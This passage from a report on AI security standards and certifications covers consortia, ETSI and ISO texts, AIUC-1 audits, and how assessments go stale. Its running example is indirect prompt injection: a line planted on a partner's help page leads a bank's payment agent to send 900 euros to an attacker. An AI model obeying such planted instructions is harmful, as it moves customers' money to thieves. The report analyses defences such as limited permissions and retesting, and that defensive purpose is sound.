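Larger consortia have a similar problem. The seven partners that CoSAI names in its description are Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon, Anthropic and IBM, all of which sell AI models, chips or cloud services. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, the subject of CoSAI's guide. Its engineers probably understand the protocol's weaknesses better than anyone, but the company has an interest in whether a weakness counts as a flaw in the protocol or a mistake by customers. Vendors also helped to write the framework for dividing responsibility between vendors and customers, which matters a great deal to the bank. The bank therefore has reason to have its own lawyer and security staff read the framework before putting it in a contract, although none of this is evidence that a member has weakened a text.

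Company texts often become consortium texts. Google gave CoSAI the data from its Secure AI Framework in September 2025, according to CoSAI's *News & Blogs*, and Cisco donated Project CodeGuard, which aims to secure AI-generated code, in February 2026. Starting from a finished text saves time, as it did when ETSI took over the UK government's code of practice. But the first draft also determines much of what people later discuss, and a company's draft is likely to reflect the products the company knows.

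The Exchange has some safeguards against commercial influence. Contributors may not promote commercial tools, and they must disclose any connection to a tool or article they cite. OWASP also publishes a list of 83 contributors, many with their employers, which is more than outsiders can learn about JTC 21's participants. But on its website, OWASP offers potential sponsors the chance to "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". Volunteers can do this for free, so sponsors are not buying exclusive access, but the offer is awkward given the promise that the guide is independent.

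Defenders of formal standards bodies can point out that these bodies have to hear from people who do not sell anything. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that the European consumer group ANEC contributed to the first AI Act standard from the beginning. Consortia have no general duty to include groups like ANEC, although the bank's customers would be the ones to lose money if the agent obeyed a planted instruction.

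Government control does not guarantee openness either. NIST runs a consortium on AI measurement with about 280 members, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the agency had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body for the most advanced models, overseen by the US government. He based the idea on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers in this way. Oversight could force such a body to listen to outsiders, but the body would still depend on the companies for its budget.

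In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, which strengthened the case for oversight. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) described this as an erosion of the voluntary system. However, each company had made these commitments on its own, and a company may find it harder to drop a rule that its competitors have also signed.

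### Too many frameworks

The consortia themselves complain that there are too many documents. In April 2026, OWASP, NIST, CoSAI, the Cloud Security Alliance and three other organisations formed MOSAIC to coordinate their work. Their announcement, *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), describes a practitioner who opens ten documents from respected organisations and finds ten definitions of "AI risk".

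The announcement also attributes security incidents to fragmentation, but its evidence does not show this. It cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 27 per cent of organisations reported breaches linked to gaps in their staff's skills. Conflicting guidance is only one of many possible causes of a skills gap.

MOSAIC's members plan to agree on basic definitions and share their schedules. OWASP has also contributed a tool that links related passages in different documents. The head of security could use it to look up a measure, such as confirming payments, and find where each framework covers that measure. She would have less to read, but she would still have to decide which advice to follow when two frameworks disagree.

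Joining MOSAIC is voluntary, and new groups keep appearing. NVIDIA's alliance started three months after MOSAIC, and Trust3 AI's consortium followed two weeks later, claiming that no existing framework supplied the protections regulators want. A company can start another consortium if it disagrees with the existing guides or wants its name on one.

### Who actually uses the documents

Information-sharing at the Frontier Model Forum is the clearest case of actual use, although Bloomberg's account relies on unnamed sources and concerns only a few companies. Standards committees' use of OWASP's material is also adoption, but it does not show how many organisations have changed their systems because of the Exchange.

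Consortia publish membership numbers more often than adoption data, but membership is poor evidence of adoption. A company can join CoSAI to follow the discussion, or for visibility, without applying any of its guides. Donated frameworks show what companies are willing to give away, and downloads would show only interest. Better evidence would come from a sample of supplier contracts, or from audits comparing what firms say they follow with what they have installed.

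The bank could write a consortium text into the vendor's contract so that its use of the text is easy to check. The contract would have to name a dated version, because contributors can change the AI Exchange at any time. Otherwise the vendor might test the agent against the attacks listed in March while the bank's assessor used the September list, and both could say they had followed the guide.

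## What do AI security standards tell an organisation to do?

The main AI security standards call for the bank to take much the same steps: working out what could go wrong, giving the agent few permissions, testing it before release and keeping logs. They differ mostly in how firmly they call for each step. None of the published ones sets a passing score, such as a limit on how often the agent may follow a planted instruction.

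### What ETSI requires

The bank's best starting point is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European Standard EN 304 223, because it is free and consists mostly of requirements. Its 13 principles cover five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The principles include 72 numbered provisions, of which 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should".

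ETSI assigns duties by role. A Developer creates or adapts a model or system, a System Operator puts it into use, and a Data Custodian controls the data it needs. The vendor is a Developer. The bank is a System Operator, and also a Developer because its staff wrote the system prompt and connected the tools. The partner company whose help pages the agent reads is arguably a Data Custodian, even if it is unaware of the standard.

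These are some of the provisions that the bank would have to meet:

- Provision 5.1.2-2: design the agent to withstand attacks on the AI, unexpected inputs and system failure.
- Provision 5.1.2-6: give the agent only the permissions on other systems that it needs in order to work, and assess their risks.
- Provision 5.2.1-1: keep an inventory of assets, including how they connect to each other.
- Provision 5.2.2-5: write, test and maintain plans for handling incidents and recovering from them.
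- Provision 5.2.5-2: test the system before deployment, with the developers' support.
- Provision 5.4.2-1: log what the system and its users do.
- Provision 5.5.1-2: delete data and configuration details securely when the system retires.

Some measures that matter a great deal for a payment agent are only recommendations, so the bank can skip them and still claim to conform. These include using independent testers with skills relevant to its system and designing the agent so that people can oversee it.

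A recommendation can become a requirement, however. If the bank relies on human approval of payments to reduce a risk, provision 5.1.4-3 requires it to design, verify and maintain the technical measures that support that approval.

Only five of the 14 provisions under the three principles on testing, updates and monitoring are mandatory, compared with 44 of the 58 under the other ten principles. This is a crude count, since one requirement to withstand attacks may take more work than ten about staff training. But ETSI is clearly firmer about what an organisation must set up than about checking later whether it still works.

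### Advice on attacks and on the computers underneath

ISO/IEC 27090 is a guidance standard in which each entry describes a threat, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. According to ISO27001security, one annex maps the attacks to stages of the life cycle and to the assets they affect. The bank could use the annex to separate attacks on a running agent from those that concern only companies training their own models. Another part covers how defences affect each other. For example, a filter that deletes suspicious lines from help pages might also delete evidence that a detection tool needs.

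ISO27001security objects that the standard's focus on detecting attacks may imply that controls cannot work against unnoticed attacks. That implication would be wrong for the bank, because a 50-euro limit on refunds protects it whether or not anyone spots the planted line.

ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers the data-centre hardware and basic software used to train and run models. ETSI wrote it for platform designers, so the bank would not apply it directly but could ask its vendor for evidence that the platform conforms.

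Some of the specification's requirements are concrete enough that an assessor could check them with a yes or no. The platform must check its own software as it starts up, and nobody may log in remotely to an account with unlimited powers. If several customers share a specialised AI chip, none of them may use the computing resources reserved for another. The specification only recommends a service for detecting attacks on the model itself. It also only recommends that the platform support the baseline requirements in EN 304 223, so a platform could conform to the newer document without supporting the older one.

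### Criteria still in draft

The European draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN/CENELEC, 2026), comes closest to setting a pass mark. According to its scope, the draft contains "objective criteria" for judging whether a security measure, technical or organisational, does its job well enough. CEN and CENELEC intend it for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, but other organisations can use it too.

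An organisation that follows the draft first establishes the circumstances its system operates in. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. For data poisoning and four other kinds of problem, the draft groups measures under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. If someone poisoned the data behind the bank's agent, "respond" would cover the immediate reaction and "control" the work of limiting the damage over time.

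A separate clause covers threats to generative AI, which includes the bank's language model. It is no more than two pages long and does not use those five headings. The clause is surprisingly short, given how many new AI products use language models.

If the draft sets a pass mark, it should be in clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria". But that clause is less than a page long, which is hardly enough for separate thresholds for every attack and type of system. The draft's opening principles also suggest flexibility. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. Another principle is that the measures do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. "Objective" may therefore mean that a provider has to write down its criteria and test against them, rather than reach the same score as every other provider.

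### Controls from NIST and tests from IEEE

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many organisations already use, by writing overlays, each of which tailors the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that overlay writers can select controls, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. For example, if a control lets each organisation choose how often staff must review logs, an overlay for payment agents could set the interval at 24 hours, giving an assessor a definite number to check.

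NIST plans overlays for five uses, including single AI agents and groups of agents that work together. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed all five as "proposed use cases" on 20 October 2026, 14 months after the concept paper. (NIST renamed the project that day because an executive order had required US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) The project's page had an outline for only one overlay, which covers predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications. NIST (2026) issued that outline for a workshop in January.

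In the meantime, the bank can apply the ordinary controls, which already cover limited permissions and logging. It could also consult the preliminary draft of NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), which organises advice by the outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework. Only one of the draft's three focus areas, securing AI systems, is mainly about protecting something like the bank's agent. The other two cover using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

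Two IEEE documents from 2023 are narrower. IEEE 3129 sets out tests for the robustness of image-recognition services, including against adversarial attacks. IEEE 2986 recommends privacy and security practices for federated machine learning, in which several organisations train a model together without pooling their data. Neither is designed for an agent that reads web pages and makes payments.

### One planted instruction

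Suppose an attacker plants the 900-euro refund instruction on the partner company's help page. The bank's staff could use the advice on prompt injection in ISO/IEC 27090 to consider the possible consequences and choose ways to detect and mitigate the attack, but the standard would not oblige them to do so.

EN 304 223 mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction but in none of its 72 provisions, so the bank has to rely on more general ones. The requirement to withstand adversarial attacks applies, because ETSI's definition covers any specially crafted input meant to make a model produce unintended outcomes. The requirement to limit permissions is more useful, because the bank would have to consider whether the agent needs to be able to send refunds to any account. If the payment tool could only return money to the account that originally paid, the planted line could not make the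 agent send 900 euros to the attacker.

ETSI (2025) warns in TR 104 128, its guide to these provisions, that an attacker can coerce an agent's actions. It suggests listing every connected system and permission, then asking a security specialist what harm they could do with that access. It also advises organisations to consider what would happen if the agent used its connections in the wrong order. The bank could do both exercises in an afternoon, and neither depends on the model's ability to recognise a malicious instruction.

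The guide also helps an organisation decide how much human oversight a feature needs. In one example, a chatbot that books appointments needs only a way for staff to cancel them, because a mistake has a low to moderate impact. A feature that offers customers personalised packages carries greater legal and reputational risks, so an employee reviews and approves each package first. A payment to a new account seems closer to the second case, since the money may be gone before anyone can cancel the payment.

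Another provision requires the bank to check and clean data and inputs "when designing the model". That timing suits training data better than a help page that somebody alters months after release. The bank would have to repeat the checks when it revised the model in response to user feedback or continuous learning, but an edit to the partner's page would not count as either. A sensible bank would check pages each time the agent fetched them, but the provision does not clearly require this.

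Developers must also tell the operator about any threat they identify but cannot resolve, and the operator must tell the users. Nobody can currently prove that a language model will resist every planted instruction, so the vendor would have good reason to warn the bank. The bank would then have to tell its customers that text on a web page might mislead the agent.

TS 104 033 recommends that the platform be able to isolate "prompt, data and reasoning" from one another to prevent injection attacks, and suggests using separate software processes or hardware channels. This separation may help, but the model still has to read both the customer's question and the help page to write an answer. The recommendation also refers to attacks by "malicious users", but the person who edited the help page may never have used the bank's agent. ETSI's committee added an item on injection attacks only in March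 2026, two months before publication.

Of the three European texts, only prEN 18282 defines indirect prompt injection. But the draft's definition of data poisoning also includes tampering with data that a system retrieves during use, so the altered help page could count as both. EN 304 223 limits data poisoning to training data. Two assessors could therefore classify the same attack differently and look for different defences. The bank can avoid this by describing the attack itself in its test plan, stating that an outsider changes a page the agent retrieves and the agent then makes a payment.

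| Document | What the bank would do about the planted line | After release | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090, as described by ISO27001security | Choose from advice on detection and mitigation | Advice covering the life cycle; no duties | None, because it is guidance |
| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Must limit permissions and test before deployment; should enable human oversight | Must log; should analyse logs, monitor behaviour and retest after major updates | None |
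| TS 104 033 (ETSI) | Ask whether the platform isolates prompts from data, which is recommended | Platform must log; should detect attacks | None for injection |
| prEN 18282, draft (CEN/CENELEC) | Identify the threat, select measures, test them and document the results | Testing linked to "life cycle triggers" | A short clause on acceptance criteria |
| NIST overlay for agents, planned (NIST) | Use the ordinary controls for now | Could set fixed intervals | Possible through set values |

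### What happens after release

Under EN 304 223, the vendor must provide security updates where possible, and the bank must pass them on to users where that applies. The bank must also tell customers in advance about model updates. It must log the actions of the system and its users, but the standard only recommends analysing those logs for signs of an attack or unexpected behaviour, and monitoring the agent for sudden or gradual changes. The bank could therefore conform to the standard even if it recorded everything the agent did but read the logs only after a theft.

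ETSI lets organisations decide how often to do the tasks it says they should do "regularly". Its guide suggests intervals ranging from continuous, daily or weekly where the risk is high to quarterly or annual where it is low. This is reasonable advice, but a bank that wants to save money can call its payment agent low-risk and check it once a year. An assessor who disagreed would have to challenge the bank's risk assessment, because the guide does not classify payment agents by risk.

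TS 104 033 follows a similar pattern. It requires the platform to log events that involve AI assets and protect those logs from unauthorised access, but only recommends that the platform prevent later changes to them. Without that protection, someone with legitimate access, such as a corrupt administrator, might be able to erase the record of a payment. ETSI also applies an older baseline for internet-connected consumer devices, which covers keeping software up to date. An annex links the platform's functions to the provisions of EN 304 223 on logging and monitoring, but has no entry for retesting after an update.

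The draft prEN 18282 may be stricter about retesting, because its requirements for verification and testing include "life cycle triggers". If changing the model or connecting a new tool counts as a trigger, the bank would have to retest without waiting for the next annual audit.

### Can the provisions decide a case?

Although these provisions are broad, an assessor can use some of them to settle a dispute without a numerical threshold. Suppose that in March the agent already had permission to change customers' contact details, although none of its features used it. The agent would fail provision 5.1.2-6, because the permission was unnecessary. An agent that went live without any testing would fail 5.2.5-2, and one without logs would fail 5.4.2-1.

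The bank's nightly test is harder to judge. The agent followed four of 1,000 planted instructions, and assessors could disagree about whether the bank has made sure that it can "withstand adversarial AI attacks". One might say yes, because so few attempts succeeded. Another might point out that attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.4 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The provision's wording allows either view. "Withstand" is vague in much the same way as "sufficiently strong", the kind of phrase that the drafting rule on verifiable requirements excludes.

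ETSI's separate specification, TS 104 216, gives guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. But EN 304 223 lists it among the documents that organisations do not need in order to conform. If an assessor took a threshold from TS 104 216, the bank could still reply that the standard does not require it.

The changes the bank had made by September are a better test of the text, because several provisions apply to them. The provision on updates, 5.4.1-2, is weak because it only recommends ("should") that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, and it doesn't define "major". On its own, it would let the bank keep relying on its March result after the vendor replaced the model.

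Other provisions make that much harder to defend. Under 5.2.3-3, developers and operators "shall re-run evaluations on released models that they intend on using", which covers the replacement because it is a released model that the bank intends to use. The vendor must also have tested any model that it releases to the bank. The bank must assess the risks of the new tool's permissions and update its threat analysis when it introduces a new setting or configuration option. Connecting a tool that can change contact details very probably counts as introducing one.

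So the bank has almost certainly broken the standard if it has done nothing since March. The standard is less clear about what the bank should have done. The provision on released models does not specify which evaluations to run again, so the bank could repeat a general test of the model without its document search or payment tool and miss the planted help page. The provisions on the new tool require a risk analysis but no new attack test, so the bank could probably satisfy them with a short written analysis.

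Two of the text's provisions also seem inconsistent. Provision 5.1.2-3 requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers the management of prompts, while 5.2.4-3 only recommends a log of changes to system prompts. If the bank had no record of who changed its system prompt in June, an assessor could cite the first provision and the bank could cite the second. The assessor would have the better argument, because a recommendation in one provision does not cancel a requirement in another.

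Some of this generality is justified, because ETSI wrote one standard for small charities and large companies, and for fraud detectors and chatbots. In its guide, ETSI rates the risk of indirect prompt injection as high for a chatbot used in recruitment but low for one that summarises internal documents. A single permitted failure rate would probably be too lax for the recruitment chatbot or needlessly expensive for the summariser. For the same reason, EN 304 223 allows operators to consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing controls.

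The drawback is that the organisation under assessment has a large say in what counts as good enough. The bank can make it harder to excuse poor results by setting thresholds before it sees them. It could decide, for instance, that no planted instruction may start a payment that the customer has not confirmed, and that staff must repeat the full attack test before any new model or tool goes live. An assessor could check both rules. But if the bank chose a much weaker rule, such as allowing one unauthorised payment in 100 attempts, it could still argue that it met the same provision of EN 304 223.

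## What does a certificate, seal or minimum checklist show?

The bank's customers will probably never learn which thresholds it chose for its agent. They are more likely to see a seal beside the chat window, perhaps backed by a certificate. That certificate could well be for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard, because independent certifiers already audit organisations against it.

### How the bank would get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

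The bank first applies to a certifier and proposes a scope, such as "customer-service AI in the retail division". The certifier works out what expertise its audit team needs and how long the audit should take. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets the rules for these certifiers, bases the audit time on how many people are involved in the organisation's AI, then adjusts it for other factors. If the bank leaves a department out of the scope, it can expect a shorter audit and probably a smaller bill.

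The audit has two stages. In Stage 1 the auditors check whether the documents are ready, which takes one or two days according to Elevate Consult's *ISO 42001 Certification Review*. In Stage 2 they check whether the bank does what its documents describe. They might interview the staff who edit the system prompt, or ask who approved the agent's access to the payment tool. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* puts this stage at one to three weeks, depending on scope.

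Auditors cannot read every record, so they take samples. Suppose the bank changed the agent 100 times last year, and three of those changes went live without approval. An auditor who picks ten records at random has about a 73 per cent chance of missing all three. If the bank had skipped approval half the time, a sample of ten would almost certainly include at least one unapproved change.

The auditors then present their findings at a closing meeting and write a report, and the certifier makes a formal decision, as Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains. If the auditors find that the bank breaks a requirement, the bank has to deal with the problem before it gets the certificate.

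The certificate lasts three years under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit after about 12 months and again a year later. Each visit takes a third as long as the first audit, so if the first audit took nine days, auditors would spend 15 days on the bank in three years. During these visits, they concentrate on how the system operates and improves, and look at only some of the controls in the standard's annex. A full recertification audit then begins the next cycle. Between visits, the certifier can carry out special audits and can suspend, withdraw or narrow the certificate.

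ISO certification is therefore periodic, and critics are wrong to call it a one-off check. Its main limit for the bank's customers is that auditors examine the management system rather than the model's behaviour. When they return in March 2027, they might check who assessed the risk of the September change of model. If nobody did, and the bank's procedures require an assessment, they should record a failure. But an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not require them to test whether the new model obeys an instruction planted on a help page.

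### What ISO/IEC 42006 added for auditors

For about a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001 came out, certifiers had no international rules specific to auditing AI management systems. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 to supplement the general rules. The catalogue entry from BSI, the British standards body, links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of the market (*BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025).

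The final draft contains three main additions:

- Competence. The certifier must define what its people need to know about AI, the relevant law and the client's business. For the bank's agent, the team would need to understand language models and customer service. No single auditor has to know everything.
- Independence. The certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may not carry out their internal audits either, even under another name such as "inspection". It can point out that something could be better, but it cannot recommend a specific solution.
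- Insurance. The certifier needs insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. This is not product liability cover, so it is not meant for a customer who loses 900 euros to a planted instruction.

The independence rule is the firmest of these, because an accreditation body can check whether a certifier sold advice to a client. The competence rule is looser because each certifier sets the depth of knowledge it expects, so one might want auditors who have built AI systems while another accepts a short course. The ISO (2025) edition has sections on all three subjects and an optional certificate template.

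### Two marks for AI systems

IEEE CertifAIEd is an ethics certification that covers transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, according to IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd*. IEEE runs it through its own conformity assessment programme. Security is not one of the four areas, although a leak of customers' data would matter under privacy. An agent could explain itself clearly and treat all customers equally, and still send money to a thief. IEEE also offers a CertifAIEd qualification for individual professionals, which is not evidence about their employers' products. A buyer who sees the CertifAIEd name on a product should ask who assessed the product and when the certification expires.

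AIUC-1 is much closer to what the bank needs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched this scheme for AI agents in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy. The first step is to choose which agent to assess. AIUC then helps the client find and fix gaps, and tests the agent with thousands of adversarial scenarios, including prompt injections and attempts to make it misuse its tools. A separate audit firm gathers evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm to do these audits.

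An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and AIUC must test the agent at least every three months to keep it valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a vendor of customer-service agents. If the bank had earned the certificate in March, AIUC would have tested the agent again by June and by September, and would have tested any replacement model within three months of its going live. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the next scheduled audit could be nearly a year away and might not include an attack on the agent. Still, AIUC-1 is not continuous assessment. Fin calls it a point-in-time assessment, and an attacker could have weeks to exploit a weakness that a new model introduced.

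The weakness of AIUC-1 is its governance. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that AIUC writes the requirements, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for agents. AIUC also accredits the auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 relies on separate accreditation bodies. In October 2026 the scheme gained a well-known partner in AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, a widely used report on how service companies protect data. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that the partners call their certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. But in November a newly accredited audit firm, Sensiba (2026), still named AIUC as the accrediting body. AIUC had approved Sensiba after watching it audit a customer-service platform.

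AIUC's help with fixing gaps would also be a problem under ISO's rules. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes AIUC's staff working with the client to update policies and develop whatever is missing before AIUC tests the result. Schellman stresses that it gives no advice itself, so the audit is somewhat separate from the repair work. The technical tests are not, because AIUC runs them and also helps with the repairs, and they are the more informative half of the assessment for a payment agent.

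### A planned method for ETSI's baseline

An independent firm could already compare the bank's agent with EN 304 223, ETSI's baseline standard, but it would have to choose many of its own tests. ETSI's TS 104 216 is supposed to supply a common method, though techUK reported in January 2026 that it was still in development. Britain's AI Standards Hub says the UK government, which is promoting the baseline, sees conformity assessment as one way to spread its use "without unnecessary burden".

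The hardest provision to assess will be the requirement that an agent "withstand" attacks. If TS 104 216 let an assessor accept a written description of the bank's defences, a small firm could afford the assessment, but the result would show little about the agent. Requiring several hundred attempted attacks through every connected tool would make the result much more useful but the assessment more expensive. The standard could also set different levels of assessment for a payment agent and a chatbot that only gives out opening hours.

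### The bank's certificate, line by line

Suppose the bank earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in March 2026 and posted a copy on its website. It might contain these five lines.

| Line on the certificate | A customer may infer | A customer may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Holder: the bank's retail division | This division passed an audit | The vendor, or the rest of the bank, passed one |
| Standard: ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Auditors found a working system for managing AI | The agent resists planted instructions |
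| Scope: development and use of AI for customer service | The bank manages the agent under that system | Anyone has tested a particular model or tool |
| Certifier: a named firm, with an accreditation mark | An outside body found the firm competent to audit AI management systems | The auditors know how to attack a language model |
| Valid from 16 March 2026 to 15 March 2029 | The certifier should return every year | The bank passed the latest visit, or the agent is still the same |

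The scope deserves the closest reading, because a few words can exclude the agent. If the scope read "governance of AI research projects", the certificate would still be genuine, but it would probably not cover the agent that handles customers' payments. A seal usually does not state the scope.

The dates are the easiest part of the certificate to misread. A customer who visits the website in September sees that the certificate is valid for another two and a half years, and might think this applies to the agent. By then the agent runs on a different model and has a second tool, but the certificate is still accurate because it never described the model.

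A copy on a website also doesn't prove that the certificate is still in force, since the certifier may have suspended it. The customer would have to ask the certifier or look for an up-to-date register. The Cloud Security Alliance runs a public register for cloud and AI providers. It already accepted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and in June 2026 the Alliance announced that listed companies could add the AIUC-1 mark (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The Alliance is not neutral about AIUC-1, because it contributed to it.

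A customer could infer more from an AIUC-1 certificate. If it named the bank's payment agent, the customer could conclude that AIUC had attacked that agent and must do so again every quarter for the certificate to stay valid. The customer still could not tell how often the attacks had worked, because that is in the report, which business buyers can request but people with a current account will probably never see. Fin advises buyers to check which products the certificate covers and which version of the standard applied, because AIUC revises the standard every quarter. Zeltser adds that buyers should ask for the latest retest and check which model versions, tools and data flows the audit included.

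A completed minimum checklist supports only the much smaller claim that the listed measures were in place when somebody checked. If the bank ticks "keeps a log of every payment the agent makes", a customer has reason to believe that the log exists, but not that anybody reads it. It also matters who ticked the box, because many checklists rely on the firm's own answers.

### The case for seals and short checklists

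The strongest argument for a minimum checklist is that it takes little time and no security staff. A three-person company that sells an appointment-booking chatbot to dentists could not spare anyone for a three-week audit, but it could work through ten questions in an afternoon. It might discover that the chatbot can read every patient's record when it only needs the calendar. Removing that access would take an hour and would protect the records even if the chatbot obeyed every instruction an attacker planted. If a full assessment were the only option, most companies of this size would do nothing.

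Checklists also make suppliers easier to compare. If the bank asks 20 vendors the same ten questions, a purchasing manager without technical training can see which ones lack a log. With a different set of questions for each vendor, the bank's staff would have to interpret 20 separate documents. Vendors also save time because they can give every buyer the same answers. The AI Standards Hub expects similar benefits from EN 304 223, including easier evidence for audits and clearer roles along the supply chain.

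A short list of yes-or-no items is easier to enforce than a general duty to be secure. Lawyers could argue for months over whether an agent was "adequately protected", but they would have much less to argue about if a vendor never installed the second login step it had promised for anyone who edits the system prompt. A public seal also makes enforcement easier, because a company that displays one without meeting its conditions has made a false claim that a competitor, customer or regulator can point to.

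Supporters also argue that baselines raise the minimum level of security. Many attackers look for the easiest target, so a measure that stops simple attacks can prevent much harm even if an expert could get round it. Certification can also help inside a company. A security manager who has asked for better logs for two years may get the money when a large customer makes certification a condition of sale. The mechanism is plausible, but how far older schemes reduced attacks is an empirical question.

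These arguments do not depend on a seal proving that a system is secure. Supporters of a baseline can accept that it catches only basic failures and still favour it, because those failures are common and cheap to fix. A seal misleads customers when they take it as a judgement on the whole product.

### The main objections

Companies have an incentive to choose a narrow scope. As Zeltser notes, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. A company with five agents could certify only the one that answers questions about opening hours, leave the four that handle money uncertified, and still show the badge on its home page. A company can also choose a narrow scope for ISO/IEC 42001, although the certifier reviews it. A simple remedy would be for a scheme to require the product's name and the date of the last test on the seal itself. Companies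 may resist this because a seal without those details is more flattering.

The firm being assessed also pays for the assessment. It can choose its auditor, so an auditor known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. Zeltser compares AIUC-1 with credit ratings. A rating agency earns its fees from the same firms whose debt it grades, and this was one reason why many grades were too generous in the run-up to the crash of 2008. He also warns that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of SOC 2. ISO/IEC 42006 stops a certifier from selling advice to the client, but the client still pays for the audit.

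Zeltser reports that AIUC's founders respond that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money on claims if they certify a weak agent and then insure it. The argument is good for agents that AIUC insures at its own risk, but it does not cover a company that wants only the certificate, because AIUC would lose nothing on claims if that company's agent failed.

It is hard to find anyone other than the bank to pay for its audit. Each customer has too little at stake to commission a test, and a government that paid for every audit would need a large budget and would have to make banks wait their turn. Accreditation helps somewhat, because a certifier that passes everybody risks losing its accreditation and much of its business. But an accreditation body sees only some of a certifier's audits, just as an auditor sees only some of a bank's records.

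The most important objection for security is that effort goes into passing the assessment instead of making the system safer. Suppose the bank has one engineer free for the two months before its audit. She could redesign the payment tool so that refunds only go back to the account that paid, or she could write the missing policies and collect signatures. If the auditor asks for the policies, she will work on those. The tests have the same weakness when the attacks are known in advance. A developer can train an agent to refuse 200 published injection prompts without making it any better at refusing new ones. The quarterly revisions to AIUC-1 should reduce this problem if the tests change along with the text and AIUC keeps some of them secret.

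This objection is weaker for some checklist items than others. A firm can satisfy "staff receive security training" with a video that nobody watches, but to satisfy "the payment tool only refunds the original account" it has to build the restriction, which then protects customers whatever the firm's motive was. A checklist made up mostly of such restrictions would be hard to pass without improving security. The refund restriction would also have kept working after the bank changed models, because it is part of the payment tool, whereas the attack tests from March were run on a model the agent no longer uses.

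## How quickly does a security assessment of an AI system go out of date?

Even if the bank's assessor did faultless work in March, the results could mislead a reader by September. The system may have changed, people may use it differently, attackers may have improved, or the agent may behave differently in real use than it did in testing. These causes take effect at different speeds, so an assessment has no single expiry date.

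### The system changes

Security test results can change a lot from one model to the next. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of jailbreaks for hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An assessment of Sol would have understated Astra's resistance to these jailbreaks.

The change can also go the other way. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that resistance to attack improved markedly from Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then lost most of that gain in a minor update, Fable 5.1. The three models were also weak against different kinds of request. The study concludes that the results of an attack test apply only to the version and category of harm tested. It tested harmful requests rather than instructions planted on help pages, so its results don't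 show how the bank's agent changed in September. They are still a good reason not to assume that a newer model is safer.

The bank knew about the September replacement, but it may not hear about smaller ones. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that providers sometimes update a hosted model without changing the address to which customers send their requests. An update can improve the average score and still break particular tasks that the old version handled correctly. The vendor could therefore truthfully report a better model even though the bank's agent had become easier to fool with one kind of planted text.

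Researchers have measured changes in tools more thoroughly, mainly in the public registry for the Model Context Protocol. Developers publish servers there, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed the description, software packages or network addresses they advertised. In 40.6 per cent, a change was silent, meaning that the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. More worrying for a bank, 370 servers (4.2 per cent) had moved to a different host under the same registry name, and the protocol does not alert agents that already use them. Most of those moves may be innocent, such as a switch of cloud provider, but customers' data would then go to a computer that no assessor had examined.

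Servers with silent changes also had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding. However, an automated scanner produced these findings, and when Kraishan checked a sample by hand, only 56 per cent were real.

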